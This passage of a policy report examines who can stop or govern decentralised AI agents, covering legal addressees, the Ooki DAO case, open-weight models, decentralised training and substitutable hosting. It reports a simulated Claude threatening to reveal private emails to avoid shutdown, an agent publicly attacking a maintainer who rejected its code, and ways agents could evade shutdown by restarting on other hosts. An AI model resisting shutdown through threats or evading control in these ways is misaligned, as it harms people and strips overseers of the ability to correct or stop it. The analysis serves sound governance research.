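Both bills would count the invented agent's keyholder as having control if the upgrade key can redirect customers' swaps. Unlike the FATF, they would not count the signers, because no signer has unilateral authority, although any two can freeze the agent's money. If two signers worked for the same company, the CLARITY Act's reference to common control would cover them, which is a legal counterpart to the problem of correlated decisions. The hosts would have no control under either bill.

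Congress has also required control that might not otherwise exist. Under the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technical ability to freeze them on a lawful order. These are tokens that the company promises to redeem for a fixed sum, such as one dollar. If the invented agent kept its fees in such a coin, the issuer could freeze them without help from any signer. The agent could still run for up to 30 days, until its prepaid hosting ran out.

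## Finding someone who can receive the demand

A regulator with a list of stopping sets knows which parties it needs, but it still has to reach them. Hu and Rong's first condition, identifiability, covers several relationships that can exist without one another. For example, a regulator can communicate with an anonymous person who reads messages, but it cannot fine that person without finding them. For each possible addressee, the regulator therefore has to ask how a demand would arrive, whether anyone would understand it, and what sort of answer to expect.

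### Named developers and deployers

A demand is easiest to deliver to a company with a name and an office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the three roles among which the European Union's AI Act divides most of its duties. A model provider develops a general-purpose model. A system provider builds an application, often on somebody else's model. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses a system under its own authority. One company can have all three roles, and the Act also covers foreign companies that sell into the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

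The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for any of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act also has a rule for people who change a system after buying it. Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' emails, and a college adapts it to decide which applicants to admit. The college becomes the system's provider under Article 25(2), because it has changed the system's purpose and made it high-risk. An amendment adopted in 2026 spells out that the seller must then supply technical documentation, explain the agent's known limitations and failures, and give the college enough access to test it. The seller is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk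 use.

This rule sensibly sends the demand to whoever made the change, but in decentralised AI that person is often the hardest to find. If an anonymous programmer makes the same change to an agent built on an open-weight model, the programmer becomes the provider in law, but the authorities do not know whom to contact. Hu and Rong make a similar point about the Act's exemptions for open-source models, which assume an identifiable provider and do not mention pseudonymous developers.

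Legal roles and the power to act can lie with different parties. In the invented exchange, the unknown keyholder looks like both the system provider and the deployer. The three hosting companies could switch the agent off today, but renting out computers probably gives them none of the three legal roles.

Even when every party is known, a party with a duty may be unable to fulfil it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on companies further down the chain to manage risks using information from those further up. A model provider cannot foresee every set of tools and permissions somebody will give an agent. A deployer knows the setting, but may be unable to monitor the agent closely or override it. Gardhouse and colleagues write that without the technical means to do so, parties with formal duties "would lack the practical tools needed to comply".

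That sentence is conditional and comes from an analysis of the Act's text, which identifies a weakness in the law's design but does not measure how often deployers run into it. The point still seems right, and it applies more strongly to decentralised systems, where a deployer may have no contract with the model's maker and no one to ask for documentation.

An agent may also depend on tools made by outside companies, such as search or payment services. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information, and an agent assembled from free components may have no such contracts.

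Regulators have some room to look beyond the three roles. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, authorities can ask online service providers and other third parties to restrict access to the interfaces people use to reach an AI system. A company that receives such a request becomes an addressee for that purpose only, even if it had no earlier duty concerning the system.

California and New York instead place their main duties on large developers. This avoids classifying each system by its purpose, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may miss capable agents from smaller organisations. It would also miss an individual who deploys a modified open-weight model, unless the state can act through the large company that published the original.

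### Anonymous accounts and wallets

Sometimes the only lead is an account name. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent. A person claiming to be the operator later came forward anonymously. Hugging Face was in a similar position for four days in July 2026.

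Shambaugh could reply to the agent in public and complain to the companies that hosted its accounts. To sue, he first had to learn the defendant's name or persuade a court to proceed without it.

On a blockchain, the search for an operator usually starts with a wallet address. Hu and Rong describe a practice called "Know Your Agent", in which an agent's wallet serves as its identifier. The best chance of linking the address to a person often comes when the operator moves money to an exchange that has checked its customers' identity documents. An operator who never does so may remain unknown for years.

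Courts can still let a claimant serve papers on such an operator by sending a token to a crypto wallet. In 2022, in *LCX AG v. John Does*, a New York court let a crypto exchange use this method to serve hackers who had stolen nearly $8 million from it. The token contained a link to the court papers, and the link recorded whether anyone clicked on it. The English High Court also allowed service by token that year, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*.

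Sending a token can be enough to make some demands of an unidentified owner. The upgrade key of a smart contract usually has a public address, so a regulator looking for the invented exchange's keyholder could send that address a token carrying a demand for true prices. The keyholder could read the demand and correct the prices without giving a name.

A court's threat can also work on an anonymous person if it concerns something the court can reach. If their wallet holds a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze, the court can threaten to have the money frozen without finding them, though it can't threaten much else.

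Delivery by token fails if nobody checks the wallet. Many owners ignore unexpected tokens because scammers send them too, and an owner may have abandoned the wallet. If an agent's own software holds the key, the token may reach a program not designed to open such messages. A recorded click is better evidence, but it shows only that a person or program opened the link.

### Token holders as a group

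In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, a group with no office and no officers. Ooki DAO governed software on the Ethereum blockchain that let customers bet on crypto-asset prices with borrowed money. The case did not involve AI, but a court would have the same difficulty finding someone to receive a demand if a DAO owned an AI agent.

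A company called bZeroX ran the software until August 2021, when its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the administrator keys to the DAO. Whoever held the keys could change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. The DAO's token holders voted on how to use them. The CFTC alleged that the founders wanted to make the business "enforcement-proof".

The CFTC could not find anyone to accept the lawsuit for the DAO, so it submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Soon afterwards, someone posted in the forum acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved this method of serving the lawsuit on 3 October.

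Four organisations asked the court to reconsider. Two of them, LeXpunK and the DeFi Education Fund, campaign for decentralised finance, and the other two, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, invest in it. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. They also said that people who cast different votes at different times had not agreed to form anything, and that the CFTC should find and serve individual members.

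Judge William Orrick rejected these arguments in the court's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He held that the CFTC had said enough, at that stage, to treat the DAO as an unincorporated association, a kind of group that people can sue under its common name. California law requires several things of such a group:

- It has at least two members, who joined by mutual consent. The token holders were people, and anyone who did not want the power to vote could have sold the tokens.
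- The members have a common lawful purpose. Theirs was to govern the DAO, and voting against a proposal or abstaining was part of that. The four organisations cited cases in which courts had found that street gangs did not qualify, but Orrick thought a trading platform was very different, since people can run one lawfully.
- The group uses a common name in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise it. Orrick reasoned that the software was allegedly operating in breach of federal law and that "someone must be responsible".

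On this reasoning, even people who held tokens and never voted belonged to the association.

The appeal to fairness is the weakest part of the argument if it is read as a general rule, because the need for a responsible party does not show that one exists. But Orrick could also rely on the fact that the token holders had keys, a treasury and a voting procedure. They discussed proposals in the forum, usually took a non-binding poll, and then held a binding vote. A group that can do this can understand a demand and decide on an answer, so it is "conversable" in Pettit's sense. A court would have much less reason to recognise a group of people who merely owned the same token and could not make decisions together.

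Orrick then had to decide whether the papers had properly reached the group. California's usual procedure for an association with no agent involves mailing the papers to its last known address, but Ooki DAO had never had an address. He relied instead on a rule that lets a court approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". The forum post helped show that this method had worked.

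At a hearing in December, the CFTC told the court that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and Orrick ordered the agency to serve them too. The CFTC already knew both men, having settled a separate case with them on the day it sued the DAO. The decision is therefore better evidence that a court can reach a group through its public channels and known members than that it can reach a group with neither.

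The DAO never appeared in court. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick called its absence a "strategic decision" because it had known about the case. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The CFTC (2023) welcomed the precedent that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The precedent is fairly weak, because in a default judgment the court assumes that properly stated allegations are true, and nobody from the DAO had contested them.

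On the facts that the court accepted, the CFTC had reached the token holders, who could have suspended trading but did not answer. Neither of Hu and Rong's gaps describes this situation. A regulator that reaches someone able to comply may still be disobeyed, and this is more likely when each member expects somebody else to bear the penalty.

Orrick also ordered the DAO's website taken down, which he thought might be the only way to give his order against further violations any effect. According to the CFTC, the judgment covered companies that provided the site's hosting or domain name. Those companies were much easier to reach than the token holders, but taking down a website does not remove a smart contract from a blockchain.

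### Is nobody there?

Hu and Rong claim that their accountability gap is more radical than the problems philosophers and lawyers have described. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in which many people contribute to an outcome and none of them alone meets the conditions for blame. Matthias's responsibility gap arises when the maker of a learning machine could not have predicted what it would do. Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs a collision, refers to a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it.

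All of these could arise from the false prices at the invented exchange, with small changes to the story:

| Problem | What happened | Whom a demand can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Forty programmers each wrote a small part of the pricing software, and nobody's part was bad enough to blame | All forty |
| Responsibility gap | One company trained the agent carefully and could not have foreseen the false prices | The company |
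| Moral crumple zone | An employee had to approve a thousand prices an hour, and the company dismissed her for missing the false ones | The employee and the company |
| Accountability gap | Somebody launched the agent, and nobody can find out who | Not the person who launched it, but perhaps the hosts |

Hu and Rong say that in the older problems a human is present somewhere and the difficulty is assigning responsibility, whereas in theirs "the category of responsible agent is absent". They make a good argument that this difference matters in practice. The usual remedies are to share responsibility among the people involved or to restore "meaningful human control" to one of them. Neither is possible if a regulator cannot find any of those people.

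But an anonymous deployer still exists, and an exchange's records or a careless email could identify them and close Hu and Rong's accountability gap. Identifying someone would not close Matthias's gap, because everyone already knows who the maker is. Matthias's problem is deeper for moral philosophy, but Hu and Rong's is worse for a regulator who has an order to deliver.

The Ooki DAO case also counts against treating the lack of an addressee as a simple fact about the technology. Hu and Rong argue that in decentralised AI, "agency laundering", or using complicated technology to hide who made a decision, becomes a feature of the architecture and is no longer a strategic choice. But the CFTC was able to identify Bean and Kistner, and if its allegations were right, they made exactly that choice.

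The strongest case for literal absence is Spore.fun, whose agents produced five generations of offspring without a human deciding to create each one. Humans did launch the first generation, so a court could ask whether they should answer for what followed. They might reply that they could not have predicted the particular agents in the fifth generation, which is the same problem Matthias raised.

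Hu and Rong used "accountability gap" differently in *Sovereign Agents*, published three months earlier. There it meant responsibility that spreads across designers, infrastructure providers and others until it seems to belong to none of them, which is much closer to Thompson's many hands. They went through the layers one at a time: a cable company does not know what its cables carry, a blockchain validator processes whatever the rules allow, and the owner of a machine with sealed hardware cannot see what runs inside it. They concluded that accountability "systematically evaporates".

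Those reasons may well excuse cable companies and chip makers from blame, but a regulator can still reach them because they have offices and lawyers. Whether they could do anything useful depends on how much causal control they have over the system.

### Creating an addressee

If nobody can be found to receive the demand, legislators could try to make sure that somebody can be found next time. One proposal, from Alan Chan and colleagues in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), is to give each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information for people who deal with it. A bank that received an odd request from an agent could then look up information about that agent.

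Hu and Rong reply that somebody has to assign the identifiers, and that an anonymous deployer on a permissionless network need not ask for one. Identifiers are therefore not enough on their own. Drivers could also go without number plates, but plates work because the police can stop a car that lacks one. Agent identifiers would similarly need banks, websites or computing networks to refuse to deal with agents that lack them. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, provides a register but does not require anyone to refuse unregistered agents.

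An identifier also has to lead to someone who can receive the demand. If the issuer never checked who applied, a victim who looks up the agent finds only a number and perhaps a wallet address. Copying makes this harder, since a hundred copies of an agent could present the same identifier.

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious scheme, with a global registry that sorts agents into four levels of risk, and special legal entities for AI that have limited liability and must carry insurance. The insurance would help victims most, because an insurer can pay them even if the person who launched the agent has disappeared. Before selling a policy, an insurer would also have a reason to ask who could stop the agent.

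In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the problem of deciding which AI did the harm. As Hu and Rong quote them, AIs lack bodies and "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". Arbel and his co-authors propose a legal entity called an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would operate. A victim could sue the A-corp without working out which of its agents, or which copy, was to blame, much as a customer can sue a shop without knowing which employee made the mistake.

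Hu and Rong accept that this would create an addressee, but object that punishing an A-corp's owners does not stop agents that run on open-weight models and permissionless computers. The owners might even end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, liable for a system they cannot alter.

The objection is correct about stopping an agent but not about paying for the damage. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million in insurance owned the invented exchange, whose customers lose $10,000 a day. Even if nobody could switch the agent off, the A-corp could compensate all of them for 100 days before the insurance ran out.

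The comparison with the crumple zone is also less convincing for the owners of an A-corp. Elish was concerned with people like the employee who had to approve a thousand prices an hour, whereas these owners would have chosen to profit from an agent, and perhaps to give up control of it. Making them pay seems fair unless they had no way of knowing what they were buying. A passive token holder in a DAO may have a better complaint. Under Orrick's definition, such a person is a member of the association, so a court that made every member pay would charge someone whose votes could never have changed a decision.

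A legislature could also refuse to register an A-corp unless its owners had a tested way to shut down its agents, much as Congress required stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their tokens. An A-corp that met this condition would have both capacities. But people who want an agent that nobody can stop would have no reason to register unless other parties refused to do business with unregistered agents.

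### Addressing the AI itself

The last possibility is to send the demand to the agent. A language model can read a court order, and a deployed agent often has an email address or a public account, so delivery may be easier than it was for Ooki DAO.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey important laws and to refuse when users tell them to break those laws. They think the law could give agents duties without giving them rights. On this view, agents would comply because of their training, so they would not need to fear punishment.

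Hu and Rong take the opposite position in *Sovereign Agents*. They say that an agent cannot be "sued, fined, imprisoned, or shamed", that its intentions come from a training process nobody fully understands, and that outsiders can manipulate it by planting false memories or instructions. The first point is an argument against relying on deterrence, so it does not refute O'Keefe and his co-authors, whose proposal does not depend on it.

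The point about manipulation is harder to answer. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it did not notice that they were exploiting it. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console when it ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent understood requests and acted on them, which is part of what an addressee must do, but it could not reliably tell which ones it should act on. An agent that obeys court orders to shut down must reject forged ones. A digital signature could prove who sent the order, but the agent would still have to judge whether the sender had authority over it.

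Another Anthropic experiment suggests that threatening an agent can make it behave worse. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulated company in which Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to the company's email. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down and reasoned that it could not pursue its goal once it was offline. It then threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. An agent can therefore understand a threat without accepting it as a reason to comply, though this one simulated setting does not show how often deployed agents would resist.

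Deciding which AI to address is also difficult. Hu and Rong cite Douglas and colleagues (2026), who distinguish the running instance, the model and the persona it presents. An order sent to one instance may never reach its copies, while an order concerning the model would affect thousands of unrelated agents that share its weights. A court can identify the person it names by their body, but an agent has no equivalent unless somebody provides one.

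Law-following design also depends on the people who build and launch the agent. Someone who wants an agent to commit fraud will choose one that will comply, or modify one until it does. The proposal is therefore most useful when deployers are careless or have lost contact with their agents. Suppose a deployer dies, leaving an agent in sealed hardware with its own wallet, and no one else has the keys. If the deployer had designed the agent to recognise a genuine court order, it could obey one by shutting itself down, which perhaps no one else could do.

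## Testing who can alter the model, its software and its hosting

Four of the six layers concern how an agent is built and run: the model, its training, the harness and the hosting. For each, a regulator needs to know who can stop or change the agent, how quickly, and whether the change would last if somebody restarted the agent elsewhere.

### Closed and open-weight models

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can simultaneously change every agent that uses the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model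 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI and Hugging Face could make it harder to get by removing the download page, but they could do nothing about existing copies. OpenAI therefore has causal control over GPT-4o but not over gpt-oss-120b, because of how it released them.

The provider of a closed model can also act against a single customer. An agent that uses a closed model sends the provider a request whenever it needs the model's output. If the provider suspends that customer's account, the agent fails at its next request and other customers are unaffected. The publisher of an open-weight model receives no such requests, so it can't see who is using the model or cut anyone off.

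The provider's control lasts only while the agent has no other model. A deployer can open a new account under a false name, or switch to an open-weight model, often by changing a few lines of the harness. How much capability the agent loses by switching depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, while Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. If an attack needs skills that only the best closed models have, a provider's refusal might delay it by a few months. A refusal would do little about the invented exchange, since an agent can quote false prices with a fairly old model.

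Publishers of open weights have to do most of their safety work before release. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing the training data, making models resist tampering, testing them against tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them afterwards.

The usual safeguards of closed models are easy to remove when people run the model themselves. They can leave out a filter that blocks harmful requests, because it is a separate program. Training the model to refuse is not much better, because users can fine-tune the refusals away. Designers of tamper-resistant models have often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked such models, even the best defences held for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes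 and cost tens of dollars.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. In one study, filtering out material on biological threats took less than 1% of the computing used for training and made the model harder to retrain for harm. But the model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper, and another team found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. So far, the evidence suggests that filtering works for whole fields of science but works poorly for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A publisher probably couldn't prevent the exchange's fraud by filtering, because an honest trader needs the same knowledge of prices.

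A developer can keep some control by holding back part of the model. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can still refuse service. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. Casper and colleagues treat split deployment as a possible stage before full release, during which the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans.

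Tracing methods, such as watermarks in the weights or statistical comparisons between models, can show which published model an agent is running. A regulator could then find the publisher and ask for technical help, but the publisher would have no more power over the agent than before.

### Decentralised training and the No-Off Problem

An agent can keep running without further training. Stopping a training run can prevent a new or better model, but it does not affect versions people have already saved.

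*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run over several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and can stop the run by instructing its own staff. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers, with no central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues found that no system had fully achieved this by 2025.

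Covenant-72B shows how strangers can share the work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which every participant had a complete copy of the model. Each trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which took 20 minutes. It then calculated how far its parameters had moved, compressed the result more than 146-fold and uploaded it. Everyone downloaded the selected results, averaged them and made the same adjustment:

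θ′ = θ − (α/R) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)

Here θ is the shared model before the round and θ′ is the model after it. R is the number of contributors, Δ₁ is the old parameters minus the first contributor's new ones (after compression), and α sets the size of the adjustment. The exchange took about 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections, so the processors were busy 94.5% of the time.

If one of 17 contributors leaves, the other 16 average their results and lose about 6% of the round's work. Each still has a full copy of the model. A regulator who found and stopped one contributor would barely slow the run, and a newcomer could soon replace that contributor.

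In a data centre, a few people can shut down a model by cutting the power. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), who works at the company Pluralis Research, considers a network whose participants supply computing power in return for part-ownership of the model. The model would keep working as long as enough of them stayed online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income and leave at about the same time, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. Long also worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could recruit participants itself.

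Long writes that all participants must agree to withdraw. This seems too strong, because by his own account the model stops once the remaining participants can no longer hold it. How many must leave depends on how the network stores the model. If everyone has a full copy, as in Covenant-72B, a single participant can preserve it. If each participant holds only one section, the model stops when all the holders of any one section leave. For example, if 320 computers were divided equally among 16 sections, the model would stop if the 20 computers holding one of the sections left, unless someone else had saved that section.

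Pluralis Research has since built a system of this second kind. The company's paper *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Each participant held one section of the model, and according to the paper nobody ever had the full weights.

Long suggests sabotage as a last resort. Outsiders could join a dangerous run and repeatedly submit bad updates, at great expense, until the run failed. This might work if the network only spot-checks contributions, but not if it can verify all of them with little computation. Covenant-72B already had some protection. A program called a validator tested a sample of updates to see whether they improved the model, and the system scaled down unusually large updates so that no contributor could dominate the average.

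The best-documented runs differ in who did the work and who coordinated it:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Who coordinated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved groups of processors at a time | Prime Intellect, a start-up |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Volunteers with their own machines | Prime Intellect, which also updated the weights |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70 in all, with an average of 16.9 contributing per round | Covenant AI's system, through a validator on a blockchain network |
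| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 computers | Pluralis Research's system, Agora |

In the INTELLECT-2 training run, volunteers did roughly four and a half times as much computing as Prime Intellect's own cluster but had little control. Their machines used the current model to attempt maths and programming problems, and the cluster then used the checked answers to update the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Volunteers could come and go without interrupting the run, but Prime Intellect could have ended it by switching off the cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the software assigning the tasks was also centralised, and they plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer design.

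Covenant-72B came closer to the situation Long described. Anyone could join without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excludes most hobbyists. The validator chose up to 20 contributors per round. The training run used Bittensor, a blockchain network, but participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an ordinary American company. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run until the organisers found other storage.

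The organisers also changed the run while it was under way. Lidin and colleagues report that participation was lower than planned, so they held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer schedule. When progress later stalled, they reduced α from 1 to 0.65. Being able to change the settings for everyone gave them a good deal of control, and they could probably have stopped the run by having the validator select nobody. They gave up that control over the model when they published the finished weights under a free licence.

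None of these runs has produced a leading model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text, but the best models of 2026 are far ahead of both. Jaghouar and colleagues reported that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the open model it started from, but Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which it seemed to do worse. Pluralis-8B had the most participants but was much smaller than Covenant-72B, which used roughly 18 times as much computing, estimated by multiplying parameters by the amount of training text.

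In 2024 Long listed five things that a large decentralised training run would need to do: work over slow connections, hold a model too big for any one participant, let people come and go, withstand sabotage and use unequal machines. No system then could do all five. Covenant-72B handles slow connections, changing membership and sabotage well, but each participant must be able to hold the whole model. Pluralis-8B divides the model among unequal machines, but at a far smaller scale. The No-Off Problem is therefore a plausible future risk for training, but so far there is little evidence of a run that its organisers could not have stopped.

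A collectively held model could be easier to govern than an open-weight one. Long wants the weights to be impossible to extract, because participants would earn nothing from a model that anyone could copy. If that worked, nobody could copy the model and remove its safeguards, and it would cease to exist if enough participants left. Long, whose company builds such systems, concludes that this approach would reduce the overall risks of advanced AI. He has an interest in that conclusion, but his argument about copying seems right as long as extraction is impossible.

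### Forked harnesses

Of the four layers, the harness is the easiest to replace. The maintainers of an open-source harness have no access to the forks that other people make of it. Hu and Rong cite the open-source harness OpenClaw and its variant Nano Claw, and argue that such forks multiply faster than any licensing scheme could track.

On a closed platform such as ChatGPT, the provider can change the harness for everyone at any time. With an open-source harness, whoever administers the machine, usually the deployer, can change the harness for the agent running on it. They can rewrite the agent's instructions or remove one of its tools in minutes.

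The maintainers may still have some influence through updates. If a deployer has set the harness to install new versions automatically, the maintainers can add a limit or remove a feature, and the agent will have the change by the next day. Because the code is public, deployers can read a change before accepting it, and if they dislike it they can refuse the update or go back to the old version. Updates therefore work well for correcting agents whose deployers are careless, but poorly when the deployer wants the harm.

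Refusing updates is risky because they often repair security flaws, and an agent with an old harness and its own money is a tempting target for thieves. Even a dishonest deployer therefore has some reason to stay close to the official version, or to find a fork whose maintainers copy the repairs but leave out the limits.

Many harnesses also use plug-ins, small programs that add abilities such as reading a calendar or trading on an exchange. Deployers commonly get them from an online registry, whose operator can remove a plug-in or block a supplier. Removing a plug-in can make it harder to set up new agents with it, but normally has no effect on an agent that already has a copy. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2016, when a programmer removed an 11-line program called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Developers of thousands of projects could no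 longer build their software, and npm restored the program within hours. Software that people had already installed kept working.

But if the plug-in only passes requests to somebody else's service, the provider of that service can refuse them at once, whichever fork the agent is running. An agent may have the code for sending emails, for example, but it still needs an email company to deliver them.

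Updates and registries are also imprecise. A maintainer who disables trading disables it for every agent that takes the update, including honest ones. To act on only one agent, the maintainer would need a way to recognise it, and a forked copy need not provide one.

The original maintainers of an AI system's software may have little influence over running agents, as Spore.fun shows. Its agents use ElizaOS, an open-source harness, but their offspring differ in how often they post, how their prompts are worded and when they trade. Hu and Rong attribute these differences to random changes made through smart contracts. If a regulator persuaded ElizaOS's maintainers to add a spending limit, the existing agents would keep their own settings unless they installed the new version.

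### Cloud companies, home computers and compute markets

Whoever runs the computer can stop the agent on it by switching it off, even if the software has been forked or the model has been published. However, the agent may start again on another computer.

A cloud company can stop an agent within minutes of deciding to do so. It also has payment details and login records that may help a regulator find the deployer. But it controls only its own servers, and a deployer with a backup can open an account at another company the same day.

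If an agent runs on a home computer, only the owner can switch it off directly, and a regulator may not know that it exists. But the agent still needs an internet connection to affect anyone else, and the internet provider knows the subscriber's name and address. A deployer who moves an agent home to avoid a cloud company may therefore be easier to find, unless they hide its traffic by routing it through other machines.

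Running on home computers also limits which models the agent can use. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its parameters in billions multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 4 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which a Mac Mini can provide. A 120-billion-parameter model needs 60 gigabytes, which an enthusiast's workstation might have. A model with a trillion parameters, such as the open-weight Kimi K2, needs 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer has.

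The number of agents matters too. Kryś and colleagues note that anyone who wants to run open models at scale still needs specialised processors, which are mostly in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford. A fraudster who could run one agent at home would have trouble running ten thousand there. Governments can therefore still intervene when a model's weights are open, at least against large operations.

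Permissionless compute markets could weaken that point of intervention. Lui and colleagues list at least eleven blockchain-based compute projects, including Render, Nosana, Akash and io.net. Each machine still has an owner who can switch it off as quickly as a cloud company could. But no single company can refuse the same customer on every machine, so if one owner disconnects the agent, its deployer can rent from another.

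The market's rules may also discourage owners from helping. Some projects require owners to deposit money, and io.net, for example, uses rewards and penalties to keep them reliable. An owner who stopped a job early to obey a court order might lose part of the deposit. The people who govern the protocol could change the penalty or exclude the agent, but they may need to vote first.

It isn't clear how good a substitute these markets are at present. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, find that mainstream AI developers have not yet adopted decentralised infrastructure to any real extent. Its promoters have mostly shown that it can work, and have done much less to compare its cost with that of centralised services. Allen and colleagues also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name. A regulator should therefore check whether one company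 runs a market's website, matches its customers or handles its payments before giving up on that market.

Even when another host is always available, a regulator can reduce the time the agent spends running. Suppose it takes 72 hours to find each new copy and have it stopped, and one hour to start another. The agent then runs for 72 out of every 73 hours, or 98.6% of the time. Halving the 72 hours lowers this only to 97.3%, so faster court orders alone achieve little against a deployer who can restart quickly. If hosts could recognise the agent and stop it within an hour, it would run for half the time. Making a restart take 72 hours, perhaps by seizing the deployer's backups, would have the same effect without faster detection.

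### Whether the layers add up to an ungovernable system

An agent needs all of its layers, so a regulator can stop it by removing every supplier in one of them. The number of suppliers that must act is therefore the number in the essential layer that has the fewest. If only three companies will host the agent, those three can stop it, even if there are a thousand copies of the model and 40 forks of the harness. This counts against Hu and Rong's claim that partial decentralisation compounds into a system that "no single intervention point can govern".

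The invented exchange shows what Hu and Rong get right. Suppose its agent uses a closed model whose provider would comply with an order with probability 0.9. As before, each of the three hosts would comply with probability 0.8, and all the decisions are independent. The table gives the chance that orders to the provider and the hosts stop the agent within a day, leaving aside the unknown keyholder and the signers.

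| | Only the three hosts will run it | It can also use a permissionless market |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on the closed model | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| It has a copy of a suitable open-weight model | 0.512 | 0 |

Gaining access to the market lowers the chance only from 0.951 to 0.900, because the provider can refuse the agent's requests wherever they come from. Switching to an open-weight model lowers it only to 0.512, because the hosts can still act together. Making both changes lowers it to zero. The effects compound, so a regulator who studied each change separately would underestimate their combined effect.

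The result is zero only because both layers have a substitute that the regulator cannot remove. If only the three hosts will run the agent, Hu and Rong are right that an order to any one of them fails, but the regulator can send orders to all three. Having no single point of intervention is a serious problem because it makes control slower and less certain, but it does not show that nobody has control.

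Substitutes also have to work together. A trillion-parameter open model can replace a closed one, and a home computer can replace a cloud server, but the home computer cannot run that model. A regulator that counts the substitutes in each layer separately may conclude that an agent is unstoppable when no available combination would do the agent's job.

At present, the deployer can almost always replace the harness with some hours' work. They can usually replace the model too, unless the task needs the newest capabilities. Hosting is also replaceable for a single agent with a small model, because the deployer can choose among many cloud companies, home computers and compute markets. Substitutes for hosting are much scarcer when the model is very large or the deployer wants to run thousands of agents, so control through data centres is most likely to work in those cases.

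Some agents also depend on something outside the model, software and hosting. Truth Terminal could have moved to another model and another server, but it would have lost its audience if X had closed its account. An agent that sells through one online marketplace, or trades on information from one supplier, has a similar weakness. A regulator who looks only at the AI components could miss the easiest way to stop such an agent.

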